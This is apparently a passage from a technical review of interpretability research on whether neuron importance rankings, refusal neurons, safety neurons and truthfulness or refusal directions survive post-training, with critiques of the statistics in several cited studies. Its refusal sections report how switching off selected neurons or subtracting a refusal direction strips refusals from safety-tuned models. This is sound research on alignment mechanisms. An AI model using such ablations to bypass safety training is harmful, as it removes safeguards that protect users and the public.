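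All four measures also share the limits of the importance score they rank by. Because CETT does not depend on direction, a CETT ranking can stay the same while every write vector turns. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes direction by multiplying the activation by the component of the write vector along the layer's total output, $z_j\,(w_j\cdot\hat d)$, where $\hat d$ is that output scaled to length 1. The score is positive when the neuron's contribution points along the layer's output and negative when it points against it, but it does not account for later layers. A gradient-based score, such as the effect formula, accounts for them to first order, so stability in such a score is better evidence of a stable causal role.

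### Rankings from one training stage to the next

The most detailed record of how training changes importance rankings comes from mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each feed-forward layer is divided into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron by multiplying its router-weighted activations, combined over all tokens, by the length of its write vector. They then computed Spearman's correlation between the neurons' scores at successive checkpoints, using the same text.

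During pre-training, the median correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.939 in the OLMoE family and 0.842 in OpenMoE. The changes accumulated, so the correlations between the first and last pre-training checkpoints were only 0.337 and 0.450. Zhou and colleagues report medians of 0.997 to 0.998 for post-training and conclude that post-training largely preserves the rankings.

That median doesn't reflect the largest change, which came from supervised tuning. The correlation between the base model and the supervised-tuned one was 0.972 in OLMoE and 0.853 in Instella, while every later step was above 0.997. Instella has three post-training steps, so the median mostly reflects the two that changed the ranking little. Supervised tuning changed Instella's ranking more than either of the two pre-training stages before it, which had average correlations of 0.917 and 0.930. Preference optimisation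 and the reasoning training after it preserved the rankings, as far as this score can measure.

An extension of the calculation above shows that replacing the top $k$ of $N$ neurons with random ones lowers Spearman's correlation to about $1-4k/N$. A correlation of 0.972 is therefore compatible with a complete change in the top 0.7% of neurons, which is more neurons than most studies of a single behaviour identify. A neuron's score can also fall because the router sends fewer tokens to its expert, even if the neuron itself has not changed.

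### Chance level and noise ceiling

An overlap between two lists of neurons is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance and how much to expect when the search is repeated on the same model. Two random lists that each contain a fraction $r$ of the neurons share, on average, a fraction $r$ of their members. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore about $r/(2-r)$, which is 0.005 for lists of the top 1% and 0.18 for lists of the top 30%. A similarity of 0.2 would be far above chance for the top 1% but barely above it for the top 30%.

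This chance level is too low because it assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be on a list, while many scores favour certain layers, or neurons with long write vectors, whatever the behaviour. Zhou and colleagues used a stricter comparison that kept the number of neurons from each expert the same as in the real lists but chose the neurons within each expert at random. At a selection rate of 6.25%, the real overlap was still 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the lists agreed on particular neurons and not just on experts. For a behaviour such as hallucination, one could also run the same search for an unrelated label and count how many neurons the two lists share.

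Zhou and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling by splitting the documents for each subject into two halves of 64 and selecting the top 6.25% of neurons using each half. Across six models, the two lists shared 58 to 74% of their neurons, while lists for different subjects shared 15 to 24%. A search in a tuned model that recovered 65% of the base model's list could therefore suggest that a third of the neurons had been lost when none had.

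One way to combine the two reference points is

$$\frac{\text{observed}-\text{chance}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{chance}}$$

An observed overlap of 40%, with a ceiling of 66% and a chance level of 6%, gives 0.57, so the variants show a little over half of the above-chance agreement that the search could have detected. The ceiling has to come from the same kind of search and amount of data, because small samples give noisier lists. It also has to include the randomness that affects the comparison between variants. If each variant generates its own answers, repeating the search with the same saved answers gives a ceiling that is too high.

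### H-neurons in Gemma and MedGemma

Cavus and colleagues applied five diagnostic checks to H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, each of which has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. Unlike Gao and colleagues in the original search, they counted refusals as wrong answers and kept every neuron with a non-zero probe weight, not just those with positive weights. Their lists may therefore include neurons that indicate refusals or correct answers.

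The probes worked well on BioASQ (AUROC 0.974 in Gemma and 0.955 in MedGemma), less well on TriviaQA (0.811 and 0.735), and only slightly on NQ-Open (0.628 and 0.612). The lists behind them contain only two to nine neurons. Cavus and colleagues ran three checks on the Gemma lists, using a repeat of the TriviaQA search that selected ten neurons.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Jaccard between resampled searches | Also chosen with an L2 penalty |
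|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

For the fourth column, they resampled the original training set five times with replacement and repeated the search on each sample. The resulting values, 0.45 to 0.69, serve as noise ceilings. Vaddi and Vaddi found a similar value, 0.467, when they changed only the random seed. For the last column, they trained a probe with an L2 penalty and took the same number of neurons, choosing those with the highest weights.

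The checks support the conclusion that neurons other than the selected ones also carry the signal. An L1 probe needs only one of two closely correlated neurons, and small changes in the data can decide which one it selects. However, the correlation check lacks a baseline. With nearly 350,000 candidates, most neurons may correlate above 0.7 with at least one other, in which case the result would mostly reflect the network in general rather than H-neurons.

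The small drops in accuracy after zeroing the selected neurons are weak evidence that those neurons have a specific effect. On 500 held-out questions with five random seeds, accuracy fell from 0.496 to 0.472 for Gemma on TriviaQA (p < 0.001) and from 0.486 to 0.477 for MedGemma on BioASQ (p = 0.026). Cavus and colleagues describe these effects as beyond those of random neurons from the same layers, but the p-values come from comparing zeroing the selected neurons with leaving them alone. Zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in Gemma, to 0.482, and raised it by 1.8 points in MedGemma, to 0.504. The drops also fit poorly with the original claim, because removing neurons that cause false answers should have raised accuracy.

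The comparison between models pairs Gemma's TriviaQA list with MedGemma's BioASQ list. The lists share three neurons (Jaccard similarity 0.231), far more than the average of 0.0002 that random lists of nine and seven neurons would share. However, this comparison changes both the model and the dataset. Within Gemma alone, the lists for the same two datasets share four neurons (0.286), so also switching models seems to reduce the overlap only a little further.

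The difference between 0.286 and 0.231 is about one neuron, and the two figures come from different runs of the TriviaQA search. If we treat MedGemma's seven neurons as independent draws, three matches out of seven give a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 82% for the true share. We therefore can't tell from these data whether most of the list survives.

Cavus and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two models on the same dataset, which would isolate the change of model, but the neurons they name allow a partial one. Neuron 4,146 of layer 16 is on both models' BioASQ lists. Neuron 3,593 of layer 26 is on MedGemma's BioASQ list and on Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and NQ-Open, but not on Gemma's BioASQ list. This neuron evidently carries some signal in Gemma, so its absence from Gemma's BioASQ list is poor evidence that the two models use it differently.

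A probe can also transfer between datasets when their neuron lists do not overlap. Gemma's NQ-Open and BioASQ lists have no neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ.

What the overlap means for post-training also depends on how MedGemma was trained. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), MedGemma's developers returned to the pre-trained Gemma 3 checkpoint, continued pre-training with medical images added at a weight of 10%, and then gave the model its own post-training. MedGemma and the Gemma chat model were therefore trained separately from the same base model, although Cavus and colleagues describe the comparison as spanning a fine-tuning shift. The shared base still makes it reasonable to match neurons by index, and neurons found in both models could well date from that base. Searching the base model for them would test this directly.

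### Stable rankings can be wrong

Ranking neurons by index number would give the same order in every variant but no information about what the neurons do. Some real importance scores come close to this. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested scores for the rows of a model's weight matrices. A row of the gate or up-projection matrix holds one neuron's read weights, but the study also included attention and down-projection rows, which don't correspond to single neurons.

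One study measured stability by ranking the rows of Llama-3.1-8B using 8 texts and again using 128. It measured causal validity by setting the lowest-scoring 30% of rows to zero and recording perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. If the scores are good, zeroing these rows should raise perplexity only slightly.

| Score | Spearman, 8 and 128 texts | Jaccard of the two lists | Perplexity after removing the lowest 30% |
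|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weight size times input size) | 0.9998 | 0.981 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.934 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.756 | 97.8 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 0.727 | 66.1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.913 | 0.635 | 830.4 |

Removing the rows that either of the two most stable scores ranked as unimportant wrecked the model. Both scores are simple averages that settle after a few texts, and neither measures how the output depends on a row. The other three scores estimate each row's contribution to the output, which varies more from text to text.

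However, instability isn't a sign of quality. LRP was the least stable score and did worst of the three attribution methods in this test. Choosing rows at random from the same layers, in the same numbers as LRP, gave a perplexity of 459, lower than LRP's choice gave. LRP seems to have found layers that could do without some rows, but not the right rows within them. Integrated gradients did much better than its matched control, with a perplexity of 97.8 against 1,301.

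Eswar and colleagues also found that two very different lists of rows could both be used to make a model refuse more harmful requests. They used LRP and integrated gradients to look for rows that make instruction-tuned models comply with such requests, then set those rows to zero. The top 1% of rows under the two methods had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.005 by chance. Yet in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing either list raised refusal of prompts about hate and crime to at least 82%. Zeroing random rows from the same layers as the LRP rows gave refusal rates of only about 27%. A low overlap between the lists for two variants may therefore mean that the search found a different sufficient set, not that the original rows had lost their effect.

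Rankings by prediction and by causal effect can also disagree within one model. Kadir and colleagues ranked the dimensions of selected attention heads by how much the probability of the right answer dropped when they set a dimension to zero, and again by how well its activation distinguished lookup prompts from simple arithmetic questions. The two rankings had the same top dimension in one of five models. In three models, the top dimensions were different but belonged to the same head, and in the last they belonged to different heads. Comparing only the top dimensions can exaggerate the disagreement, because two dimensions with nearly equal scores can easily trade places. But in Qwen3-8B, the dimension with the largest causal effect was a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.665, while dimensions drawn at random from the whole model averaged 0.728.

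The amount of overlap is a weak guide to causal effects even when the shared units matter. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the SAE features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after writing out its reasoning. Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing random features active in only one of the two conditions. But across five models and four datasets, cases with above-median cosine similarity between the activations had an above-median causal effect only 54% of the time, where no relation would give 50%. The Jaccard similarity of the active features was an even weaker guide.

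### Choosing candidates

Ranks are most useful for narrowing hundreds of thousands of neurons to few enough to test by intervention, and they can do this without being very stable. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models that get stuck in loops when listing many items, such as all 88 constellations. It ranks neurons by activation times gradient, as in the effect formula, with the log-probability of the repeated token as the output quantity.

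To check the rankings, they captured six separate loops in each of two models and ranked the neurons of one layer for each loop. For loops from the same prompt, the Spearman correlation between rankings averaged 0.056 in the E4B model and 0.122 in the 31B model, and the top-100 overlaps were 0.097 and 0.205. The overlaps were about the same for loops from different prompts, at 0.081 and 0.198.

These overlaps are low but well above chance. A layer of E4B has 10,240 neurons, so two random lists of 100 would share about one, whereas an overlap of 0.097 corresponds to about ten. The overlaps also illustrate a noise ceiling, because a search in another variant of E4B that recovered 10% of the original top 100 would agree with the first search as well as the first search agrees with itself.

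The candidates were still useful. Lazaridis and colleagues tested edits on complete generations and chose to remove three neurons from E4B. On new random seeds and prompts not used for the selection, the number of loops in 96 generations fell from 18 to 2. Removing random neurons from the same layer left about 15 loops on average. The evidence is narrower than the 96 generations suggest, because all the loops occurred on four prompts that paraphrased earlier ones. Because the researchers chose the final edit by its effect on behaviour, its success doesn't validate the ranking by itself.

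A preference for stable ranks would favor neurons that rank highly on more than one prompt. In the 31B model, removing only the neurons that ranked highly on two different prompts left 9 to 11 loops in 64 generations, compared with 13 originally. Removing every neuron that ranked highly on at least one prompt eliminated all the loops. This combined set had 1,062 neurons and the shared sets had far fewer, so size may explain much of the difference. Still, discarding neurons that rank highly on only one prompt risks discarding some that contribute to looping.

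A causal test can also mislead if it uses the same data that was used to select the neuron. In the smallest model, E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 generations that the researchers had used to choose that neuron. On 96 new generations, the same edit only reduced loops from 6 to 4, removing 5 and causing 3 new ones.

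## Refusal: similar neurons, different effects

Refusal provides the closest published example of neurons that respond alike in two variants but affect the output differently. Herring and colleagues ran the same search and intervention on the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They found similar late-layer neurons in both versions, but switching these neurons off greatly reduced refusals only in the tuned models.

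They conclude that tuning changes function rather than structure. Their Nous Research post on the same work, *Model Neuroscience*, says that the structure is present in the base model and that alignment training connects it to a "behavioral gate". The data support part of this, but they don't show what happens to any individual neuron between the base model and the tuned one.

### Refusal rates before and after

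In each model, Herring and colleagues selected the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons whose average activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. They counted refusals on a benchmark of 100 harmful requests with a classifier that detects typical refusal phrases. The table shows the percentage of requests refused before and after the intervention. The last column comes from a second evaluation of the tuned models, which used more prompts to select the neurons.

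| Model | Base, before | Base, after | Tuned, before | Tuned, after | Tuned, second evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 20.2 | 90 to 34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 8.1 | 57.6 | 26.3 | 84 to 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 | 2.0 | 88.9 | 5.1 | 90 to 34 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1 | 3.0 | 72.7 | 12.1 | 86 to 18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.1 | 3.0 | 97.0 | 26.3 | 93 to 12 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1 | 11.1 | 92.9 | 34.3 | 90 to 58 |
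| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2 | 16.2 | 82.8 | 13.1 | 87 to 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.4 | 21.2 | 65.7 | 5.1 | 78 to 8 |

In the first evaluation, the average refusal rate fell from 75% to 18% in the tuned models and from 12% to 8% in the base models. The tuned models' accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by at most one point, so broad damage to the models does not explain their drop in refusals.

The unmodified tuned models refused at quite different rates in the two evaluations, with the largest gap for Llama-3.2-1B (43% and 90%). The paper attributes this to the number of prompts used to find the neurons, but that number can't affect an unmodified model. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt format or the length of the answers. The drop in refusals was large both times, so the result for tuned models still holds, but small differences between refusal rates aren't very reliable.

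Counting refusal phrases may also exaggerate the change. Compliance scores assigned by a language model rose by only 6% on average for Llama and 31% for Qwen. Many Llama answers had apparently lost the refusal phrase without becoming much more compliant.

### How similar the neurons are

Because Herring and colleagues searched each model separately, the similarity they emphasise is in how the top neurons are distributed across layers. They give layer counts for two pairs of base and tuned models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the last three of 16 layers held 82% of the base model's top 200 neurons and 87% of the tuned model's. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last three of 36 layers held 72.5% of the base model's and 58% of the tuned model's.

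But this pattern isn't specific to refusal. In searches for neurons involved in capitals and subject–verb agreement, 80 to 89% of the neurons found were in the same layers in Llama, and 57 to 69% in Qwen. This may be partly because the score ranks neurons by raw activation differences, which favours layers with large activations whatever the prompts are about.

Of the 200 refusal neurons in each list, the base and tuned versions shared only 17 in Llama and 28 in Qwen. Two random lists with the same concentration in late layers would share about one, so some neurons do remain detectors after tuning. Most of the list changed, though, and the paper gives no noise ceiling to compare this with. The lists are probably noisy, because the paper used only eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The overlaps for capitals and agreement were not consistently higher.

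Another problem is that the harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic. The harmful ones concern crimes such as car theft and phishing, while the harmless ones concern things like baking and changing a tyre. A neuron that responds to crime as a topic would make the list even if it had nothing to do with whether a request is acceptable. Switching off such a neuron in a base model should mostly change the content of the text, which is what Herring and colleagues observed.

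So the interventions in the base and tuned models acted on mostly different neurons. Tuning may have changed the effects of the same neurons, but the tuned search may also have found neurons that the base search missed. Switching off the neurons found in the tuned model in the base model as well would help to distinguish these explanations. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) does match neurons by index, and reports that the matched neurons already separate harmful from harmless prompts in base versions of Qwen3 but become active on different tokens after tuning.

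### A changed effect or a floor effect

The intervention can remove very few refusals from a base model that refuses only 2% of requests. Refusals fell in base models that started with more of them, from 12.1% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 35.4% to 21.2% in Qwen2.5-72B. The percentages are consistent with 99 prompts per model, which would mean 96 refusals across the eight base models before the intervention and 64 after. A drop that large would rarely happen by chance, so the paper's statement that base models show no change in refusal behaviour is too strong. However, the paper reports no control with random neurons, and any disturbance to a base model's text might remove some phrases that count as refusals.

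A floor effect probably doesn't explain the whole difference either. A low starting refusal rate limits how many percentage points the rate can fall, but not the factor by which the odds (refusals divided by other answers) can fall. In Qwen2.5-72B, the intervention cut the odds of refusal by a factor of about 36 in the tuned model and 2 in the base model. In Llama-3.1-70B, the factors were about 19 and 4. This is some evidence of a real difference, though not proof, because the same change in logits flips more answers when many lie close to the threshold.

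Amplifying the neurons would largely avoid the floor effect, since a model that seldom refuses can still refuse more often. But the paper's only amplification results for base models are example outputs for one question, from two pairs of base and tuned models. When Herring and colleagues doubled the neurons' activations, neither base model refused. The tuned Llama model refused in stronger terms, while the tuned Qwen model began repeating itself. The question was also one of the eight harmful prompts used to find the neurons, and the unmodified base Llama model only repeated the question. Nous Research lists the loss of quality under amplification as an open question and a comparison of base and tuned circuits as future work.

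Three findings would help to separate the explanations:

- The same change to the same neurons shifts the logit margin between refusing and answering by different amounts in the two variants. This would point to a changed effect even if no answer flips. Equal shifts would point to a floor.
- The difference remains after the base model has seen enough examples of refusals in its prompt to refuse about half of the requests. A floor could then no longer hide a reduction.
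- Amplification makes the tuned model refuse more requests but leaves a base model with the same starting refusal rate unchanged, in a full count and not just in examples.

All three need a comparison with random neurons from the same layers. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) uses much of this design for models that process both images and text. It adds up the probabilities of 17 refusal openings at the first token, replaces activations with an average instead of zero, and compares the candidates with 300 control neurons. The summed probability is more sensitive than a count of refusals, but the logit margin would be better for base models.

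### Base models that refuse more often

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher refusal rates in base models. On a set of harmful questions, the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused 48.0%, 35.2% and 15.6% of the time. Herring and colleagues measured only 4.0% for the base version of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of questions and prompt format may strongly affect the refusal rate.

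Yu and colleagues searched the feed-forward layers for a small circuit that refuses when run alone and whose removal makes the model comply. The circuits contained less than 1% of the units. Removing them lowered refusal on a second benchmark to between 0% and 0.63%. The share of harmful requests the models answered rose from 48.4% to 91.2% in Llama, from 32.7% to 88.7% in Qwen and from 42.1% to 88.1% in Mistral. Removing the same number of random units had a much smaller effect.

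This is good evidence that small parts of a base model can strongly affect refusal, but weaker evidence that the search found the parts that normally produce refusals. The search chose units so that the model would comply without them. Choosing units this way is itself a kind of training, and the random sets were not optimised like this. The circuits also refused 100% of harmful questions when they ran alone, but so would a circuit that refuses every question. And the units are rows of weight matrices, including down-projection rows, which don't correspond to single neurons.

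Independent searches at a single checkpoint found different circuits, with an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.26. Yu and colleagues then tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse and searched for a circuit at each checkpoint. The similarity between circuits from neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the base model's circuit had a similarity of about 0.60 to later ones.

Each search during tuning started from the previous checkpoint's circuit, which favours overlap, while the repeated searches started independently. The higher overlap during tuning (0.60, against 0.26 for the repeats) therefore doesn't show that circuits survive tuning better than they survive a repeated search. A fair ceiling for the overlap during tuning would come from searches on one checkpoint that also start from an existing circuit.

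### Carrying activations from an aligned model to an unaligned one

Separate searches can't show whether a base model would respond to the activity of a tuned model's neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, which Chen, Wang and colleagues first released in 2024 and published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tests this directly. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who studied fake citations.)

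The researchers made a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and then a safer version of each with DPO. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between these two versions during generation, and called roughly the top 5% safety neurons. Then, as a less safe model generated text, they overwrote the activations of its safety neurons at each token with those of the DPO model on the same text. This restored over 90% of the DPO model's safety performance on several benchmarks, without harming general ability. It worked in base models as well as supervised ones. The effect fell quickly when they used sets of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking.

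The patch changes only the activations of neurons at fixed positions. The write vectors and everything outside the patched set still belong to the receiving model. The patch can work only if that model's later layers can turn these activations into a safer answer, so its success shows that the activations are sufficient, given the rest of the unaligned model. In the effect formula, $\nabla m\cdot w_j$ is already suitable for enough of the neurons, but the base model lacks the right $z_j$.

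That seems to be the reverse of Herring and colleagues' account, in which activations already distinguish harmful requests and tuning changes their effects. But the two studies select different neurons. Herring and colleagues compare prompts within one model, which tends to select neurons that respond to some feature of the request. Chen, Wang and colleagues compare models, so they tend to select neurons whose activity has changed with training. Both accounts could hold in one model if the first group of neurons feeds the second more strongly after tuning.

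The training method also makes the transplant easier. In the 2024 version, the researchers used (IA)³, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns multipliers for activations. For Llama 2 7B, these multipliers came to 0.005% of the parameters, or about one for each of its 352,256 neurons. Training could therefore change how strongly later neurons act but not which directions they read, so a base model's later layers were bound to be largely compatible with the transplanted activations. They might not be compatible after ordinary fine-tuning of all weights, and the researchers say the consequences of that for safety neurons are unknown.

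Sufficiency also doesn't establish what the neurons do. The DPO model processes the text again at every token, and the patch copies some of its neuron activations into the base model. In Llama and Mistral, most safety neurons are in deep layers, where they may largely determine the next word. The base model might refuse because the patch supplies the words, not because the patched neurons recognise harm. The patch also covers five percent of neurons, about 50 times the share that Herring and colleagues switched off.

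Chen, Wang and colleagues do provide a rough noise ceiling. They trained five models with different random seeds, and the lists of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%. Yu and colleagues' repeated searches agreed far less, but they changed the search on a fixed model, while Chen, Wang and colleagues ran the same search on models retrained from the same base. Their rankings also average over around 40,000 activations per neuron.

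A further experiment shows that being on a safety list doesn't determine a neuron's effect. About 15,000 neurons appeared on both the safety and helpfulness lists. In Llama 2, giving the safety-trained model the helpfulness-trained model's activations for these neurons raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 and its harmfulness score by 9.7. Doing the reverse lowered the helpfulness-trained model's scores by 3.5 and 12.9. The scores moved in the same directions in Mistral and Gemma. A researcher who ran a fresh search could find these neurons in both models and conclude that the safety neurons had survived, even though their activations in the helpfulness-trained model make answers less safe.

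### Which components carry refusal after tuning

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) locates safety neurons elsewhere, mostly in attention and in early layers, and finds that they amount to less than 1% of the parameters. Herring and colleagues could not have found safety neurons in attention because they searched only feed-forward neurons. Zhao and colleagues also report that training only the neurons they identified lowered the harmfulness scores of three base models from around 100 to between 5.3 and 13.8.

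Success in training a set of neurons is weak evidence that they were special before training. When Yu and colleagues applied Zhao and colleagues' method to Llama-3-8B, the model stopped answering harmful requests on both benchmarks, but it also refused 86.4% of harmless test prompts, up from 0.8%. Yu and colleagues also tried supervised tuning on random units. Averaged over four seeds, the tuned model answered 20.3% of harmful requests, down from 50.3%. Training the same number of units from their refusal circuit reduced the rate to 5.5%. The choice of units mattered, but training random ones gave about two thirds of the improvement.

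Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of the effect of preference training passes through the neurons most associated with toxic text. In four models, those neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24% of that effect, and the rest came from shifts across the feed-forward neurons. Toxicity isn't the same behaviour as refusal, but the result is a reason not to assume that training acts mainly on the neurons that best represent a concept.

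The training method matters too. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tuned three base models on example answers, on answers with reasoning about safety, and with a preference method called ORPO. Causal effects on refusal peaked in late layers every time, but different components produced them, so the location of the peak is a poor guide to which components are responsible. In Llama-3.1-8B, one attention head dominated after tuning on example answers, the feed-forward part of layer 31 dominated after training with reasoning, and ORPO spread the effect over several feed-forward parts. The ORPO run used a different selection of prompts, so the training objective may not account for all of its difference.

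Some evidence suggests that tuning builds on existing structure. In small models trained on artificial copying tasks, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) finds that refusal training relies on the components that mattered most for the task after pre-training. Refusal depended on attention alone after one pre-training curriculum, but also used the feed-forward part after another. This result is about whole components, so individual neurons inside them could have changed roles.

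Safety training can also build a new mechanism without changing the existing safety neurons. *SafeNeuron* (2026) identifies these neurons, freezes them and trains the model further, so any additional safety has to come from other parameters. Researchers who searched the resulting model could find the original neurons unchanged and still miss much of what now produces refusals.

Later training for other purposes may instead leave a safety mechanism in place but overpower it. *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* (Wang, 2025) argues that this happens when developers turn chat models into reasoning models. Removing neurons related to reasoning sharply reduced harmful responses, while removing random neurons did not. But a model that reasons less well may also be less able to give a harmful answer, so this reduction alone doesn't prove that an older refusal mechanism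 is working again. The evidence would be stronger if also switching off the chat model's safety neurons brought the harmful responses back.

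## Knowledge, truthfulness, confidence and learned features

Models learn most of their refusals in post-training, so changes in refusal neurons are not very surprising. Findings about factual knowledge carry over better, because models learn most of it in pre-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds of behaviour in the base, supervised-tuned and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and adds other models for refusal and confidence. Except for confidence, its tests concern the residual stream, and a finding about the stream can survive even if the neurons that write to it change.

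### Where a model looks up facts

Causal tracing uses patching to locate information. Du and colleagues took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four worked examples, the model had to answer TRUE or FALSE. The researchers recorded the residual stream on the true statement, then ran the false one and overwrote a single vector, at one layer and one token, with its value from the true run. The higher the log-ratio of P(TRUE) to P(FALSE) after this change, the more that layer and token contribute to the answer. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of their contributions.

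In Llama, the base model's maps correlated with the tuned models' maps at 0.979 to 0.998 across seven datasets. In Mistral, the correlations were between 0.97 and 0.999, except for one of −0.08. That one came from a supervised-tuned model that leaned strongly towards TRUE on false statements, which left little for patching to change. The maps agreed just as well on the one dataset made up of facts from the tuning data.

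The experiment's design accounts for part of this agreement. The two statements in most pairs differ only in their subject, so before the first layer only a patch at the subject can matter. After the last layer, only the vector at the final token determines the answer. Any model that can do the task will show both patterns. The researchers also set values in the lower half of the range to zero before correlating the maps, which hides small disagreements. A comparison with an unrelated model would show how much of the correlation comes from the shared base. Llama and Mistral would suit this comparison because both have 32 layers and split the city statements into the same token pattern.

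The maps are also too coarse to show what happens to individual neurons. Each location on a map represents a whole residual-stream vector, which sums the outputs of all earlier layers. Herring and colleagues found that most of the neurons on their lists for capital cities changed with tuning, but the maps could look the same even so.

A second experiment tests the later layers more directly. Du and colleagues patched vectors from the base model's run on a true statement into the tuned model's run on a false one. This nearly always worked, while patching from the tuned model into the base model often failed. They conclude that the tuned model can still use the base model's representations of knowledge but has also developed new ones.

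Patching from the base model into the tuned model succeeds, which shows that the tuned model's later layers still respond suitably to the base model's activations. The failures in the other direction are harder to interpret, because a patch replaces the whole vector, including anything else tuning has changed, and this could disturb the base model for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A useful control would be to patch the tuned model's vectors for the same false statement into the base model, which should leave the answer at FALSE.

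### Exchanging truthfulness directions

A direction in the residual stream can also represent whether a statement is true. Du and colleagues calculated it as a difference in means,

$$t = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{false}}$ are the average residual-stream vectors at the last token of true and false statements. They used layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. The directions from the base and tuned models had high cosine similarity.

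They then used the directions in two ways. As a probe, $t$ classifies a statement by the dot product of its vector with $t$. As an intervention, they added $t$ to the stream to turn FALSE into TRUE, or subtracted it to do the opposite. They measured the intervention by how much of the possible change it achieved. If $P$ is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) on false statements before the intervention and $\tilde{P}$ is the average after it, the effect is

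$$\frac{\tilde{P}-P}{1-P}$$

For example, a move from −0.9 to 0.62 covers 1.52 of a possible 1.9, an effect of 0.8.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers tested each dataset with a direction calculated from the other five.

| Statements about | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Intervention effect, own direction | Intervention effect, base direction |
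|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base direction works about as well as the tuned model's own direction, and the results for Mistral are similar. Accuracy is a stricter measure than AUROC here, because it would have fallen if tuning had shifted the scores across the probe's threshold. The intervention results are good evidence for a causal claim, even though the paper describes no control with random directions. A random disturbance might push answers towards TRUE or towards FALSE, but it would be unlikely to push them towards whichever answer the researchers chose. The base direction had similar effects in the base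 model, at 0.61 to 0.83.

However, the experiment measures only one-word verdicts on simple statements, so it doesn't show whether the direction affects how truthful the models are when they write freely.

A stable direction also doesn't require stable neurons. More than 170,000 feed-forward neurons, along with the attention heads, write to the residual stream by the end of Llama's layer 12, and changes in some of them can offset changes in others. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments on true and false statements, individual neurons in later layers kept their roles after tuning, but the strength of their effects often changed.

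### Refusal directions

Du and colleagues calculated refusal directions in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and chose the layer and token that worked best in each model. To reduce refusals of harmful requests, they subtracted the stream's component along the direction at every layer. To cause refusals of harmless requests, they added the direction at one layer. The table shows the percentage of requests that the tuned models refused.

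| Tuned model | Requests and intervention | No intervention | Own direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B supervised-tuned | Harmful, removed | 99 | 79 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful, removed | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Harmful, removed | 85 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Harmful, removed | 98 | 0 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B supervised-tuned | Harmless, added | 1 | 100 | 85 |
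| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmless, added | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Harmless, added | 3 | 68 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Harmless, added | 2 | 75 | 9 |

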